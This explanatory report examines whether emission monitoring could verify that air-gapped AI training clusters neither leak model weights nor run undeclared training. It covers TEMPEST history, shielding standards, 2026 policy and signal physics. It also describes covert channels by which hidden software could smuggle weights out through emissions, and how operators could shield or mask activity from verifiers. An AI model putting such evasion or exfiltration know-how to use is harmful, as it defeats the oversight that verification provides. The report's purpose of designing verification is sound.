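# Electromagnetic emission monitoring as a check on air-gapped AI training clusters

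## Air-gapped AI clusters, stray emissions and the two claims to be checked

Electromagnetic emission monitoring is a way to learn what equipment is doing by measuring the radio waves, magnetic fields and electrical disturbances it gives off. Governments have studied such signals since the Second World War, and the United States and NATO call the subject TEMPEST. A newer idea is to apply the same measurements to the large computer clusters that train artificial intelligence. If two states agreed to limit AI training, or to declare it to each other, each would want to check the other's facilities. Some of those facilities might have no network connection for an inspector to watch, and stray signals might supply some of the missing evidence.

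### Clusters, weights and the air gap

An AI training cluster is a set of specialised chips wired together closely enough to work on a single job. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators, which perform many multiplications at once. Each server holds several chips, commonly eight. Servers are stacked in racks, and the racks stand in rows in a hall. Copper cables usually carry data within a rack, and optical fibre links one rack to the next. Leading developers were already working near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

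Training on the cluster produces a file of weights, the numerical values the model has learned. Anyone who has this file and enough chips can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The RAND paper describes producing such a file as a billion-dollar-scale undertaking. A thief who copies it avoids that expense and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

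Besides the risk of theft, an operator who had promised to run a model at only one site could break that promise by sending a copy to another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that many possible rules depend on knowing about every running copy of a model. One approach they consider promising is to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely.

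Training changes a model's weights. The chips run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, work backwards to find how much each weight contributed, and adjust the weights slightly. They repeat this cycle for weeks or months, pooling their results over the links between them. Inference uses the model to answer prompts, with its weights fixed. Training and inference load the chips and the links differently, so it may be possible to tell them apart by measurement. But training by reinforcement learning also includes long stretches of inference, because the model makes many attempts at a task and training then favours the attempts that scored well.

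An air-gapped computer system has no network connection to the outside world. The air gap keeps an intruder on the internet from reaching the cluster and removes the ordinary way of sending out a large file. It also keeps the cluster out of distributed training, in which several sites exchange updates over a network and act as one cluster. Scher and Thiergart treat distributed training as a serious difficulty for any limit on large training runs, because groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could combine to carry out a large run.

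People still walk in and out of an air-gapped building, and some could carry a drive. Hardware and software arrive from suppliers, who may have tampered with them. Power cables, heat, sound and radio waves all cross the wall. An air gap also does not limit what the chips compute. An isolated cluster can train as large a model as its hardware allows, and nobody outside will see any network traffic from it.

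### Why electronics give off signals

Any changing electric current produces a changing magnetic field, and part of the energy can travel away as radio waves. The transistors in a chip switch billions of times a second, each switch draws a tiny pulse of current, and the wiring that carries the pulses acts as an unintended antenna. Power supplies and voltage regulators also switch, at much lower rates, and the load on them rises and falls with the work the chips are doing. Some of the disturbance leaves through the air and some travels back along the power cables, though shielding and filters reduce it. Regulatory limits on emissions from commercial equipment are meant to stop one device from interfering with another, so equipment can meet them and still leak information.

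The emission carries information about the chip's work because the current depends on which operations the chip performs and, to a smaller extent, on the data it processes. Specialists use the term compromising emanations for unintended signals that reveal the information a machine is processing. They are one kind of side channel, a physical by-product of computing, such as radio emission or power draw, that reveals something about the computation.

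A covert channel is a path never meant for communication that someone deliberately uses to send data. The same emission can be a side channel or a covert channel. A chip's radio noise is a side channel if it happens to show that a long job has started, and a covert channel if hidden software varies the chip's work so that the noise encodes a message. A verifier (the party that checks whether the rules are being kept) has to exploit side channels to find out what a cluster is running, even though the operator may be trying to suppress them. It also has to check whether data is escaping, which means detecting covert channels whose designers have good reason to make the signal look like ordinary noise.

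### The two claims

The operator of an isolated cluster might be asked to support two claims about an agreed period. "No weights are leaving" means that neither a copy of a protected model's weights nor enough fragments to assemble a usable copy left the facility by any route. "No unregistered training is running" means that the operator declared every job that changed a model's weights and used more than a set amount of computation.

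The training claim needs that threshold. Baker and colleagues restrict their analysis to large-scale use, which they define as the amount of computation that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. They do this partly because verification often relies on sampling and approximation, which makes a small violation hard to tell from statistical noise. A verifier who accepts this definition also accepts that someone may be training small models unobserved.

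Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is to check that the operator's reports of its declared uses of computing power are true and that the reported work is within the rules. The second is to check that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones.

A receiver placed near a cluster can help only with data centres the verifier already knows about. For these, Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done, the verifier tests whether the entries are correct, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. The method is attractive because it replaces a claim that no forbidden run happened with a long list of things that did happen, each of which somebody can check.

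Without such a list, both claims remain statements that something did not happen, and a silent receiver does not prove either of them. How much silence is worth follows from Bayes' rule. Let *d* be the probability that the monitoring raises an alarm if there is a violation, and *f* the probability of a false alarm if there is none. After a period with no alarm,

odds of a violation = earlier odds × (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*).

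Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator is cheating, and false alarms never occur. If the equipment would catch 95% of violations, a quiet period lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If it would catch only 20%, the chance falls to about 8%, and the verifier has learned almost nothing. The value of a quiet period as evidence therefore depends on *d*, the probability of detecting a violation, when the operator is trying to hide it.

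For the weights claim, *d* has to cover every route by which weights could leave. A radio receiver has no chance of catching a drive in somebody's pocket. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that a cheat who wants to avoid being caught will target the part of a verification scheme with the lowest chance of detection, so the scheme is only as strong as that part. Emission monitoring could at most establish the narrower claim that no weights are leaving by certain kinds of signal above a certain strength.

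The absence of a signal means something different for the training claim, because a working cluster always produces some emissions. If a receiver picks up nothing from a building full of running chips, most likely it is too far away or the shielding is good, and the reading can't show whether the chips are training. The verifier needs to get a clear signal from the cluster and then identify the workload from it.

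### Where the verifier stands

How much a verifier can detect, and how far it can trust the results, depends on where the operator lets it put its instruments. A verifier working outside the fence without consent is in the position of an intelligence service. It chooses its own equipment and need not tell the operator what it can detect, but it has to work at whatever distance it can get and without knowing what is inside. RAND's paper lists national intelligence as one of six possible layers of verification and says that it may be feasible for one state acting alone. The paper also says that intelligence work is more adversarial, that its effectiveness is unclear, and that third parties find the results hard to verify. An accusation based on a secret receiver may persuade only the government that owns the receiver.

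With consent, the verifier can openly install instruments at the site boundary, whether at the fence, on the outer wall or where the power cables enter. This puts the instruments closer to the cluster and gives the verifier steady access. The verifier may also be able to ask the operator to run a known job, which would provide a labelled example to compare with later readings. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying a chip's work from non-invasive measures such as power consumption is likely to be difficult against a well-resourced state. They think it could still be feasible, especially if the verifier has temporary access to the code, which would yield relevant, correctly labelled data.

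If the operator lets the verifier inside, the verifier can put instruments next to the chips. The network taps and analog sensors that RAND has proposed are instruments of this kind. Network taps copy the data passing between chips, and analog sensors record quantities such as power use. Physics is no longer the main obstacle at this range, but the operator has to worry about what else the instruments might record, including the weights that the arrangement was supposed to protect.

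Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws a parallel with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. Seismographs outside a country could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so only on-site inspections could settle the remaining doubt. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not seismological findings, and every inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The talks produced no comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checking. Daley argues that AI has a worse version of this problem, because better analysis improves detection but also lets the inspector infer more about everything else at the site.

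The parallel is limited because an underground explosion is a single violent event that the state responsible cannot disguise as routine activity, while training is routine in a data centre. A verifier monitoring emissions would have to pick out one job among many that use the same chips.

### Policy in December 2026

No known international agreement in force calls for monitoring AI training runs, by their emissions or by any other physical measurement. The schemes that would need such monitoring are still proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a group of states that would cap the size of training runs. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Under Daley's milder reference case, the two countries would forbid any training run above a set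 amount of computation unless it was declared in advance and monitored. He offers this as a deliberately demanding example to reason with, and he acknowledges that a state expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to sign. In September 2026, the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* also treated a cap on training computation, and the tools to check it, as still to be built.

Interest has grown during the year. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (amodo) reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all the computing it uses, job by job. They concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that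 extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under strong adversarial pressure.

Governments have gone less far. In September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies reached an accord that includes independent audits but is voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury Secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As reported, neither US-China agreement lets either country see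 inside the other's data centres.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law needs five ratifications to take effect, including three by Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The European Union ratified it in May 2026, but in mid-2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed no date of entry into force.

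At the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A starting point could be agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

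Also on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that included Chinese researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They examine how broad aims could become concrete, checkable claims. They say that the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take further research and testing.

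## What the declassified record and published standards show

Some of what governments have learned about compromising emanations is now public. Most of the record concerns cipher machines and office equipment, and many sensitive passages are redacted, but it does give some measured distances. It also includes a few cases in which an emission showed only that a device was in use, which is closer to what a verifier of AI training would need.

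### Bell Labs and the 131-B2 mixer

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy enciphered their teletype traffic with a Bell Telephone device called the 131-B2 mixer. It combined each character of a message with a character of random key from a paper tape that operators used only once, so an eavesdropper who had only the enciphered text could not break the cipher. The fullest public account of how the mixer still leaked messages is *TEMPEST*, a history that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote in 1972 and declassified in 2007. A researcher testing a mixer in a Bell laboratory noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab each time the machine stepped. After studying the spikes more closely, the researcher could read the message from them.

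Bell told the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch. Its officers doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny pulses in the field and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road from a Signal Corps cipher centre about 80 feet (24 metres) away. They recorded for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text the centre was processing.

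This is one of the few public accounts of eavesdropping on a working installation that give the distance, the recording time and the share of text recovered. The conditions favoured the engineers, though, because their own company had made the machine, so they could study another copy at leisure, and because the machine handled text slowly, one character at a time. Even so, the NSA's historian remarks that later analysts rarely worked as fast.

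Within about six months, Bell had suggested three remedies that specialists still use. Shielding encloses a machine in metal to hold in radio waves and magnetic fields. Filtering removes the leaked signal from power and signal cables. Masking hides the leaked signal among other signals. Bell built a modified mixer with shielding and filtering, but had to encase the machine almost completely. The enclosure made it hard to cool and maintain, and made the controls hard to reach. The Signal Corps rejected the modified mixer and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around each communications centre. Such a zone extends only 50 feet from its middle, less than the distance at which Bell had just read the traffic.

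After the war the people involved went home and the problem was forgotten. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered it in the same mixer and reported reading plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. Filters reduced the leakage along cables fairly well but did nothing about radiation through the air. The NSA's predecessor then required signals intelligence stations to control the area within 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypes at once, or obtain a waiver. According to the history, the 200-foot figure was arbitrary. Officials chose it because it was the largest zone that most stations could control, and they had no hard evidence that interception became impractical beyond it. Distances in old security rules are therefore poor evidence of how far a signal carries.

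The agency then examined every other cipher machine, and all of them radiated. Rotor machines also leaked through the power line, because its voltage varied with the number of rotors moving. The leaks were harder to suppress than to find. In one attempt, engineers made a teletypewriter's relays operate together, so each character produced one spike instead of five. But the spike's size still varied by character, and analysts could still read it quickly.

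The history gives general ranges of half a mile or more through the air, in some cases, and a mile or more along cables or water pipes, but does not tie them to particular machines. Testers in the field could read the Friden Flexowriter, an electric typewriter that served as a computer terminal, at up to 3,200 feet (just under a kilometre).

Evidence that foreign services used such methods against American posts is mostly circumstantial. In 1962 an officer in Japan found a hidden antenna under the eaves of a hospital building, perhaps a hundred feet from his cipher centre. It had disappeared by the next day. In 1964 searchers found more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow, as well as a large metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area. Soviet interference rules from 1954 were stricter for teletypewriters than for much noisier industrial motors, which would make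 sense if the officials who wrote them knew that teletypewriters leaked text. The history does not establish what the listeners recovered, if anything.

British intelligence had a clearer success around 1960, when MI5 and GCHQ found plain text leaking onto the French embassy's enciphered telex cable in London. In *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, Kuhn (2006) notes that there are few published examples of an attacker gaining a practical benefit from compromising emanations. Secrecy must account for some of this scarcity, since a service that can read a rival's traffic has good reason to hide it.

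### Van Eck's demonstration

In 1985 Wim van Eck, an engineer at the research laboratories of the Dutch post and telephone authority, showed that an ordinary television set could be used to eavesdrop on a computer monitor by picking up its emissions. Until then, most civilian specialists had believed that only well-equipped professionals could do this. As van Eck explains in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, the monitors of the time drew their pictures line by line, much as televisions did. They also amplified the picture signal to several hundred volts before it reached the tube, which usually made it the strongest part of what the monitor radiated. This signal was similar enough to a broadcast for a television to display it. It lacked only the timing information that keeps a picture still, which van Eck supplied with an add-on costing about $15.

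He obtained a clear picture at about 50 metres from monitors in plastic cases and about 10 metres from those in metal ones. None of the monitors exceeded the radio interference limits then under discussion. The Dutch radio authorities had already received complaints from people whose televisions were picking up the screens of a nearby travel agency.

Van Eck's larger figure, about a kilometre for a plastic-cased monitor, is an estimate that he did not test by recovering a picture at that range. He allowed for a directional antenna, reflections from nearby objects, and stronger emissions at frequencies that televisions could not then receive. If received power falls with the square of distance, extending the range from 50 metres to a kilometre requires a 400-fold improvement. His values for the antenna and reflections account for a factor of about 20. The stronger emissions would have to provide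 another factor of about 20, which is possible.

Van Eck demonstrated the technique publicly in February 1985, working with the BBC in London. His team used equipment in a small van with a ten-metre mast to pick up the screens of machines inside buildings. Van Eck reports that they worked in daylight and many people watched, but nobody asked what they were doing. The BBC showed part of the result on its science programme *Tomorrow's World*. In an earlier trial, the team had parked outside a building where someone was using a word processor and photographed the text that appeared on their own television.

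These results changed opinion about who could eavesdrop, but they depended on picking up a monitor's picture, and a training cluster has no equivalent. The picture is a favourable target because the monitor redraws it almost unchanged dozens of times a second, which gives the eavesdropper many chances to receive it, and because it is meant for human eyes, so a person can recognise it through a lot of noise.

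### What the public parts of the standards require

The published standards describe the methods of protection fairly fully. *Background on TEMPEST*, a US Congressional Research Service memorandum (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), lists four that the government has used since the war: shielding, filtering, masking and distance.

In NATO's zoning system, distance and shielding are interchangeable. Its equipment standard, SDIP-27, has three levels. Equipment at the strictest level must be safe from an attacker about a metre away, for instance in the next room. The middle level is for places where an attacker can get no closer than about 20 metres, and the least strict is for places where the limit is 100 metres. Surveyors measure how much a building weakens outgoing signals and assign each room to a zone, which determines the equipment it may hold. A room with heavy walls near the fence may therefore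 qualify for the same equipment as a flimsier one much farther back.

For the most sensitive work, an NSA specification for shielded enclosures requires at least 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, which leaves at most one ten-billionth of a signal's power. Every cable, pipe and air duct has to pass through the metal without weakening the shielding, and the door has to be kept shut. American staff overseas sometimes left the door open on an early type of shielded room, which they nicknamed the "meat locker".

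Other rules separate red circuits, which carry secrets in readable form, from black circuits, which carry only enciphered or harmless data. Installers keep red and black equipment apart or put shielding between them, and fit filters where cables leave the protected area. This is meant to prevent leaks like the one at the French embassy, in which a cable that should carry only enciphered text picks up the original from nearby equipment and carries it out of the building.

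Masking is harder to judge. The old ten-teletype rule was based on the assumption that a group of machines would hide the emissions of any one of them. Van Eck found that a roomful of terminals gave no real protection, because even terminals of the same model radiated most strongly at different frequencies. Jaikaran and Benson are more favourable to masking in modern data centres, where many machines run at once, and treat it as a side benefit of cloud computing, along with the sites' hardening and physical distance from outsiders. They give no measurements, and a cloud hall running thousands of unrelated jobs differs from a cluster in which all the chips work in step on one job.

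Ordinary interference rules limit the strength of a device's emissions, whatever causes them. TEMPEST testers look instead for emissions that vary with the secret data. A machine might therefore pass a TEMPEST test while still giving off enough noise to show that it was running. A verifier could use that noise if it escaped the room.

The limits on how strong a revealing signal may be remain largely secret. SDIP-27 is classified, and the released version of the American test standard has its limits and procedures blacked out. Van Eck had the same problem in 1985, when even allies did not know the US requirements. This secrecy makes it harder to plan monitoring of a rival, because the limits presumably reflect what the NSA thinks a capable receiver can pick up, and an outsider would need that knowledge to estimate *d*, the probability of detecting a violation.

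The existence of a standard also does not show how many buildings meet it. Jaikaran and Benson found no sign of a uniform policy across the US government. A 1981 directive left each agency's head to manage the risk. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a checklist for US military inspectors, bases countermeasures on a risk assessment, chiefly at posts overseas, and acknowledges that they may not be feasible in the field. Congress's audit office last reviewed the Pentagon's programme in 1986 and apparently did not assess whether the protection worked. In March 2026, two members of Congress asked it to review the programme again, in a letter that Senator Ron Wyden's office (2026) published.

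### Radio receivers and television sets

Some investigators have used emissions only to learn whether a device was in use. From the 1950s, MI5 tried this against hidden radio receivers, under the codename RAFTER. Soviet agents in Britain took coded instructions from short-wave broadcasts, which they could receive without transmitting anything. But most radios of the period contained a tuning oscillator that leaked a weak signal, and the signal's frequency depended on the station. MI5 could, in principle, use this signal to find a radio that was switched on and tell what it was tuned to.

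The main public account is *Spycatcher*, the 1987 memoir of Peter Wright, a former MI5 scientist. Household radios leaked in the same way, so MI5 needed to find a set tuned to a Soviet transmission during the broadcast. Wright describes one van search through back streets that failed amid interference and reflections from lamp-posts and other metal objects. The memoir shows that the principle worked on some receivers, but it is weak evidence of how often the method found a spy.

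Britain's television detector vans applied similar methods to ordinary households, where watching live television without a licence is a criminal offence. *TV Detector Vans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the technology through articles in a Post Office engineering journal. Early vans sensed the magnetic field that steered the beam inside a television tube, and later ones picked up the set's oscillator, as RAFTER did. By 2013 the method had changed from detecting radio emissions to detecting light. The most recent detector with a public description, found in a search warrant application that the post reproduces, uses a large lens to collect light escaping through a window and analyses its flicker.

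The post suggests that the real vans probably disappeared long ago and that the authorities kept up the story as a deterrent. Official documents show that the BBC, which has run the licensing system since 1991, still uses some kind of detection equipment, but that the equipment plays a small part in enforcement. According to the Department for Culture, Media & Sport's *TV Licence Fee Enforcement Review* (2015), proof usually comes from an enquiry officer who sees the offence or a householder who admits it. There were 153,369 convictions in England and Wales in 2013. Officers can also ask a magistrate for a search warrant if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion and no other way to get the evidence.

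TV Licensing Blog's *BBC Confirm Detector Vans Never Used in Court* (2011), written by a campaigner against the licensing system, published a BBC lawyer's reply to a freedom of information request. The lawyer said that the licensing authority had by then used detection evidence to obtain search warrants, but not in court. When a search confirmed the offence, prosecutors relied on what the officers had found. Magistrates had therefore considered detector readings in private, but no defendant had been able to challenge one at trial. The BBC kept the right to use detection evidence in court in future. In TV Licensing Blog's *Surveillance Regulator* (2024), the campaigner wrote that prosecutors were still not using it in court.

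The 2024 post also quotes a July 2022 report by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which inspects the BBC's use of surveillance. All the authorisations the inspectors examined concerned households that had withdrawn permission for officers to approach the door. The inspectors found that only a small number of deployments led to further action, such as a search. They thought the equipment might not have kept up with changes in how people watch television.

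Little else is public. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2008) allowed the BBC to withhold the number of its detectors, how often it used them and their technical specification. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2013) upheld a similar refusal on the grounds that people who cannot estimate their chance of being caught are more likely to pay. This secrecy may work on households, which cannot test the equipment, but it would work less well on a state, which can place receivers around its own data centre and find out roughly what an outsider could detect.

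Television detectors also had to establish what a set was showing, just as a verifier of AI training would have to establish which job the chips were running. Owning a working television was never proof of an offence. When the 2015 review appeared, a person without a licence could lawfully watch films on demand, but not a live broadcast on the same screen. The BBC knew what was on the air at any moment, and could presumably compare the flicker in a window with the programme. A verifier has no such reference for an undeclared training run.

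### From eavesdropping to verification

TEMPEST specialists recover content from a known type of machine or suppress emissions from their own side's equipment. Nobody developed these skills to certify that a rival is doing nothing forbidden, which requires a higher detection rate. An eavesdropper who reads one message in ten may be very successful, but a verifier who misses nine violations in ten has a *d* of 10%, too low for a quiet period to be strong evidence of compliance.

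A verifier may also know less about its target than the eavesdroppers in these earlier cases did. Jaikaran and Benson point out that an eavesdropper would probably need to know the type of device, where the emission arises and where the data is going. Bell's engineers knew all of that, and van Eck could buy the monitors he studied. A verifier might learn it too if the operator declared its hardware and ran known jobs for comparison. An operator hiding a training run on unfamiliar chips would do neither, and decades of experience with teletype emissions would not help the verifier much.

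For the BBC, a reading that could not support a conviction could still help justify a search, which produced the proof. An agreement on AI could make similarly modest use of emission monitoring by treating a suspicious emission as grounds for an inspection. The parties would have to agree in advance that such a reading entitled the verifier to enter the site, which would be hard to settle, as the test-ban negotiators found in 1963. They would also have to decide how much the verifier must disclose about its equipment.

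### Emission protection in AI security guidance

AI developers have their own reason to care about emissions, which is to keep others from stealing their models. Much of the current work uses the scale of security levels that *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced. The top level, SL5, describes a system that could plausibly withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on AI company staff and former government officials, has begun to write detailed requirements for that level. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

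The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) places every system that can reach the protected models on an air-gapped network inside "red zones". Each zone needs radio shielding, power conditioning to stop anyone from analysing the load on the supply lines, and a complete ban on wireless devices. It should have no windows unless safety codes require them, and any window must have radio and optical shielding. The systems that handle the weights also go into shielded racks, so their signals would have to get through two barriers.

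The draft takes its emission limits from existing government documents, including a 1992 TEMPEST test standard. To comply, a private company would need access to limits that the government has not published. The task force acknowledges more generally that some of its requirements may need government involvement. It also says that this first version needs substantial revision, and it aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

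RAND has also designed a facility for running finished models at the same level of security. The published summary of *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) emphasises strict partitions between systems, one-way data links, and mathematical proof that critical components behave as intended. The summary does not mention emissions. Because the design is for inference, it would not be a template for a training cluster.

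Outside classified buildings, protection of this kind appears to be rare. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used security standards with the needs of AI training sites and concluded that data-centre standards rarely recommend adequate emission controls except for classified work. After consulting 21 security experts, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks. It added that outside researchers have trouble checking this because the designs are proprietary. Both papers give expert assessments, and neither organisation reports having measured emissions at a working site.

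US standards bodies have started to address AI data centres specifically. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats to these facilities and gaps in their protection. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), connects the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's agenda (2026) for a workshop on the subject includes talks on the SL5 requirements, a RAND standard for SL3 (the middle level), and a framework from the government's AI standards centre.

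Wide adoption of the SL5 draft would make the clusters with the most valuable weights the hardest to monitor from outside. Adoption will take time, because builders have to plan shielding and power conditioning into a facility from the start, and the task force warns that operators cannot add such features at short notice. Many clusters already in use may never get them, and monitoring with an outside receiver would be most likely to work at those sites.

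## What physics allows a receiver outside the building to learn

Distance and walls weaken the signal that reaches an outside receiver, and what remains has to stand out against noise. Textbook physics limits how much the receiver can learn from it. The same limits apply to a verifier trying to recognise a training run and to anyone trying to send data out.

### Decibels and distance

Engineers count losses in decibels (dB) because the ratios are so large. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a handbook from the US Navy's construction command, defines the effectiveness of a shield as

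SE = 10 log₁₀(*P*₁ / *P*₂) dB,

where *P*₁ is the power arriving without the shield and *P*₂ is the power that gets through it. Every 10 dB divides the power by ten, and 3 dB roughly halves it. Successive losses add up. A signal that loses 40 dB to distance and 20 dB to a wall has lost 60 dB, which leaves a millionth of its power.

How fast a signal fades with distance depends on its wavelength. Close to the source, in the near field, most of the energy stays around the source instead of travelling away. The near field of a small loop of current falls with the cube of distance. Power is proportional to the square of the field, so a receiver ten times farther away gets a millionth of the power, a loss of 60 dB. In the far field, the energy travels as a radio wave and spreads over an ever larger sphere, so a tenfold increase in distance reduces the power by only 20 dB.

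The near field ends at roughly a sixth of a wavelength from the source (the wavelength divided by 2π), and NAVFAC describes a transition region that extends to about 1.6 wavelengths. At 1 GHz, a typical frequency for a processor's clock, the wavelength is 30 cm and the near field ends at about 5 cm. At 100 kHz, the wavelength is 3 km and the near field extends to nearly 500 metres. A receiver at the fence is therefore in the far field of the cluster's high-frequency signals and in the near field of its low-frequency ones. Between 1 metre and 100 metres, a gigahertz signal loses 40 dB, while a low-frequency magnetic signal from a small source loses 120 dB, a factor of a trillion.

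Real electronics follow these rules only approximately. Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu (2017), in *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals*, measured emissions from a processor on a small circuit board at distances of up to 3 metres. A mixture of inverse-square and inverse-cube terms fitted the slow signals well, but the inverse-cube rule they had expected did not. The mixture means a loss of between 40 and 60 dB for each tenfold increase in distance. The gigahertz signals faded as radio waves should. The board was running only a repetitive test program, so the results are better evidence of how quickly signals fade than of the range at which anyone could recognise a real job.

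The 60 dB rule also assumes that the source is much smaller than its distance from the receiver. The power cables along a row of racks can form a loop several metres across, and the field from such a loop falls at the full rate only at distances well beyond the loop's length.

Walls weaken the signal by an amount that is hard to predict. Kuhn's *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* collects published measurements of about 4 dB for a double plasterboard wall, 7 dB for 20 cm of concrete block, and 5 to 45 dB for whole buildings at the frequencies of FM radio and older television. Inside a building, signal strength can change by 20 dB within a metre. The signal power reaching the street could therefore differ ten-thousandfold between identical clusters in different buildings, and a verifier could not apply a result from one site to the other without new measurements. Background noise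 also varies, and Kuhn takes it to be about 10 dB higher in a city than at a quiet rural site.

Some emissions still escape an ordinary building. Kuhn calculates that equipment can comply with civilian interference limits and still emit pulses that a receiver could, under ideal conditions, pick up kilometres away. His calculation is for video signals, which repeat. Adding up *N* identical repeats improves the ratio of signal power to noise power by a factor of *N*, because the signal adds in step while the noise partly cancels. Training also repeats a cycle, but each cycle handles different data and takes a slightly different time, so only the coarse pattern would build up in this way. Kuhn thinks it unlikely that other unintended emissions would gain substantially more from such processing than video does, with the possible exception of covert channels created by malicious software.

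### What metal stops

A metal sheet reflects part of a radio wave. The rest drives currents in the metal, which turn its energy into heat. The field shrinks by a factor of about 2.7, or nearly 9 dB, over each skin depth:

*δ* = √(*ρ* / π*fμ*),

where *ρ* is the metal's electrical resistivity, *f* the frequency and *μ* the magnetic permeability, a measure of how strongly the metal responds to a magnetic field. Raising the frequency a hundredfold makes the skin depth ten times thinner. In copper it is about 8.5 mm at 60 Hz, the frequency of the American mains, and about 2 thousandths of a millimetre at 1 GHz.

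*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a three-week study published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the skin depth of mild steel at 800 MHz as about 0.007 mm. A sheet 1 mm thick is therefore about 140 skin depths and would absorb about 1,200 dB. No conceivable receiver could detect what remained, so any signal at that frequency detected outside a steel room must have come through an opening.

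Shielding is less effective against low-frequency magnetic fields. Metal reflects them poorly, as NAVFAC explains, so a shield must rely mainly on absorption, which is weak at low frequencies because the skin depth is large. Steel absorbs them better than copper because its permeability is more than 200 times as high. Even so, the TEMPEST specification that the NAVFAC handbook follows applied its 100 dB requirement only to higher-frequency signals. For magnetic fields it required 20 dB at 1 kHz, rising to 90 dB at 100 kHz. MIRI cites a measurement through a centimetre of copper in which the transmitted field hardly varied with frequency below 200 Hz and had vanished by 100 kHz.

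A good shield therefore still lets the lowest-frequency fields through, but they are of little use to a receiver at the fence. They fade fastest with distance, and outside the building the fields from ordinary mains wiring interfere with them. They also vary too slowly to carry much data. Published demonstrations of magnetic signalling through metal have reached about 100 bits per second at most. A sensor close to the wall might show that a large load inside was rising and falling.

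### Thousands of chips at once

The chips in a cluster all emit at the same time, and how their signals combine depends on timing. According to Kuhn, the powers of two waves add if their timing is unrelated, but if the waves are identical and in step, their voltages add, giving four times the power of one wave. For *N* similar chips, the total is *N* times the power of one chip when their timing is unrelated and *N*² times when their signals are identical and in step.

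In a hall where 10,000 chips run unrelated work, each chip contributes a ten-thousandth of the total emitted power, which puts it 40 dB below the combined output of the others. A more sensitive receiver does not help, because it picks up the other chips equally well. The NSA's old rule about running ten teletypes at once relied on this effect, but ten machines mask any one of them by only about 10 dB. The masking is weaker still if the machines radiate at different frequencies, as van Eck's terminals did.

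Chips training on a single job go through the same steps at nearly the same time, then pause to pool their results. The parts of their emissions that follow this shared rhythm reinforce each other, so 10,000 chips produce 10,000 times the amplitude of one chip. The unrelated parts grow only a hundredfold in amplitude. The ratio of the rhythmic part to the unrelated part is therefore 40 dB higher than for a single chip.

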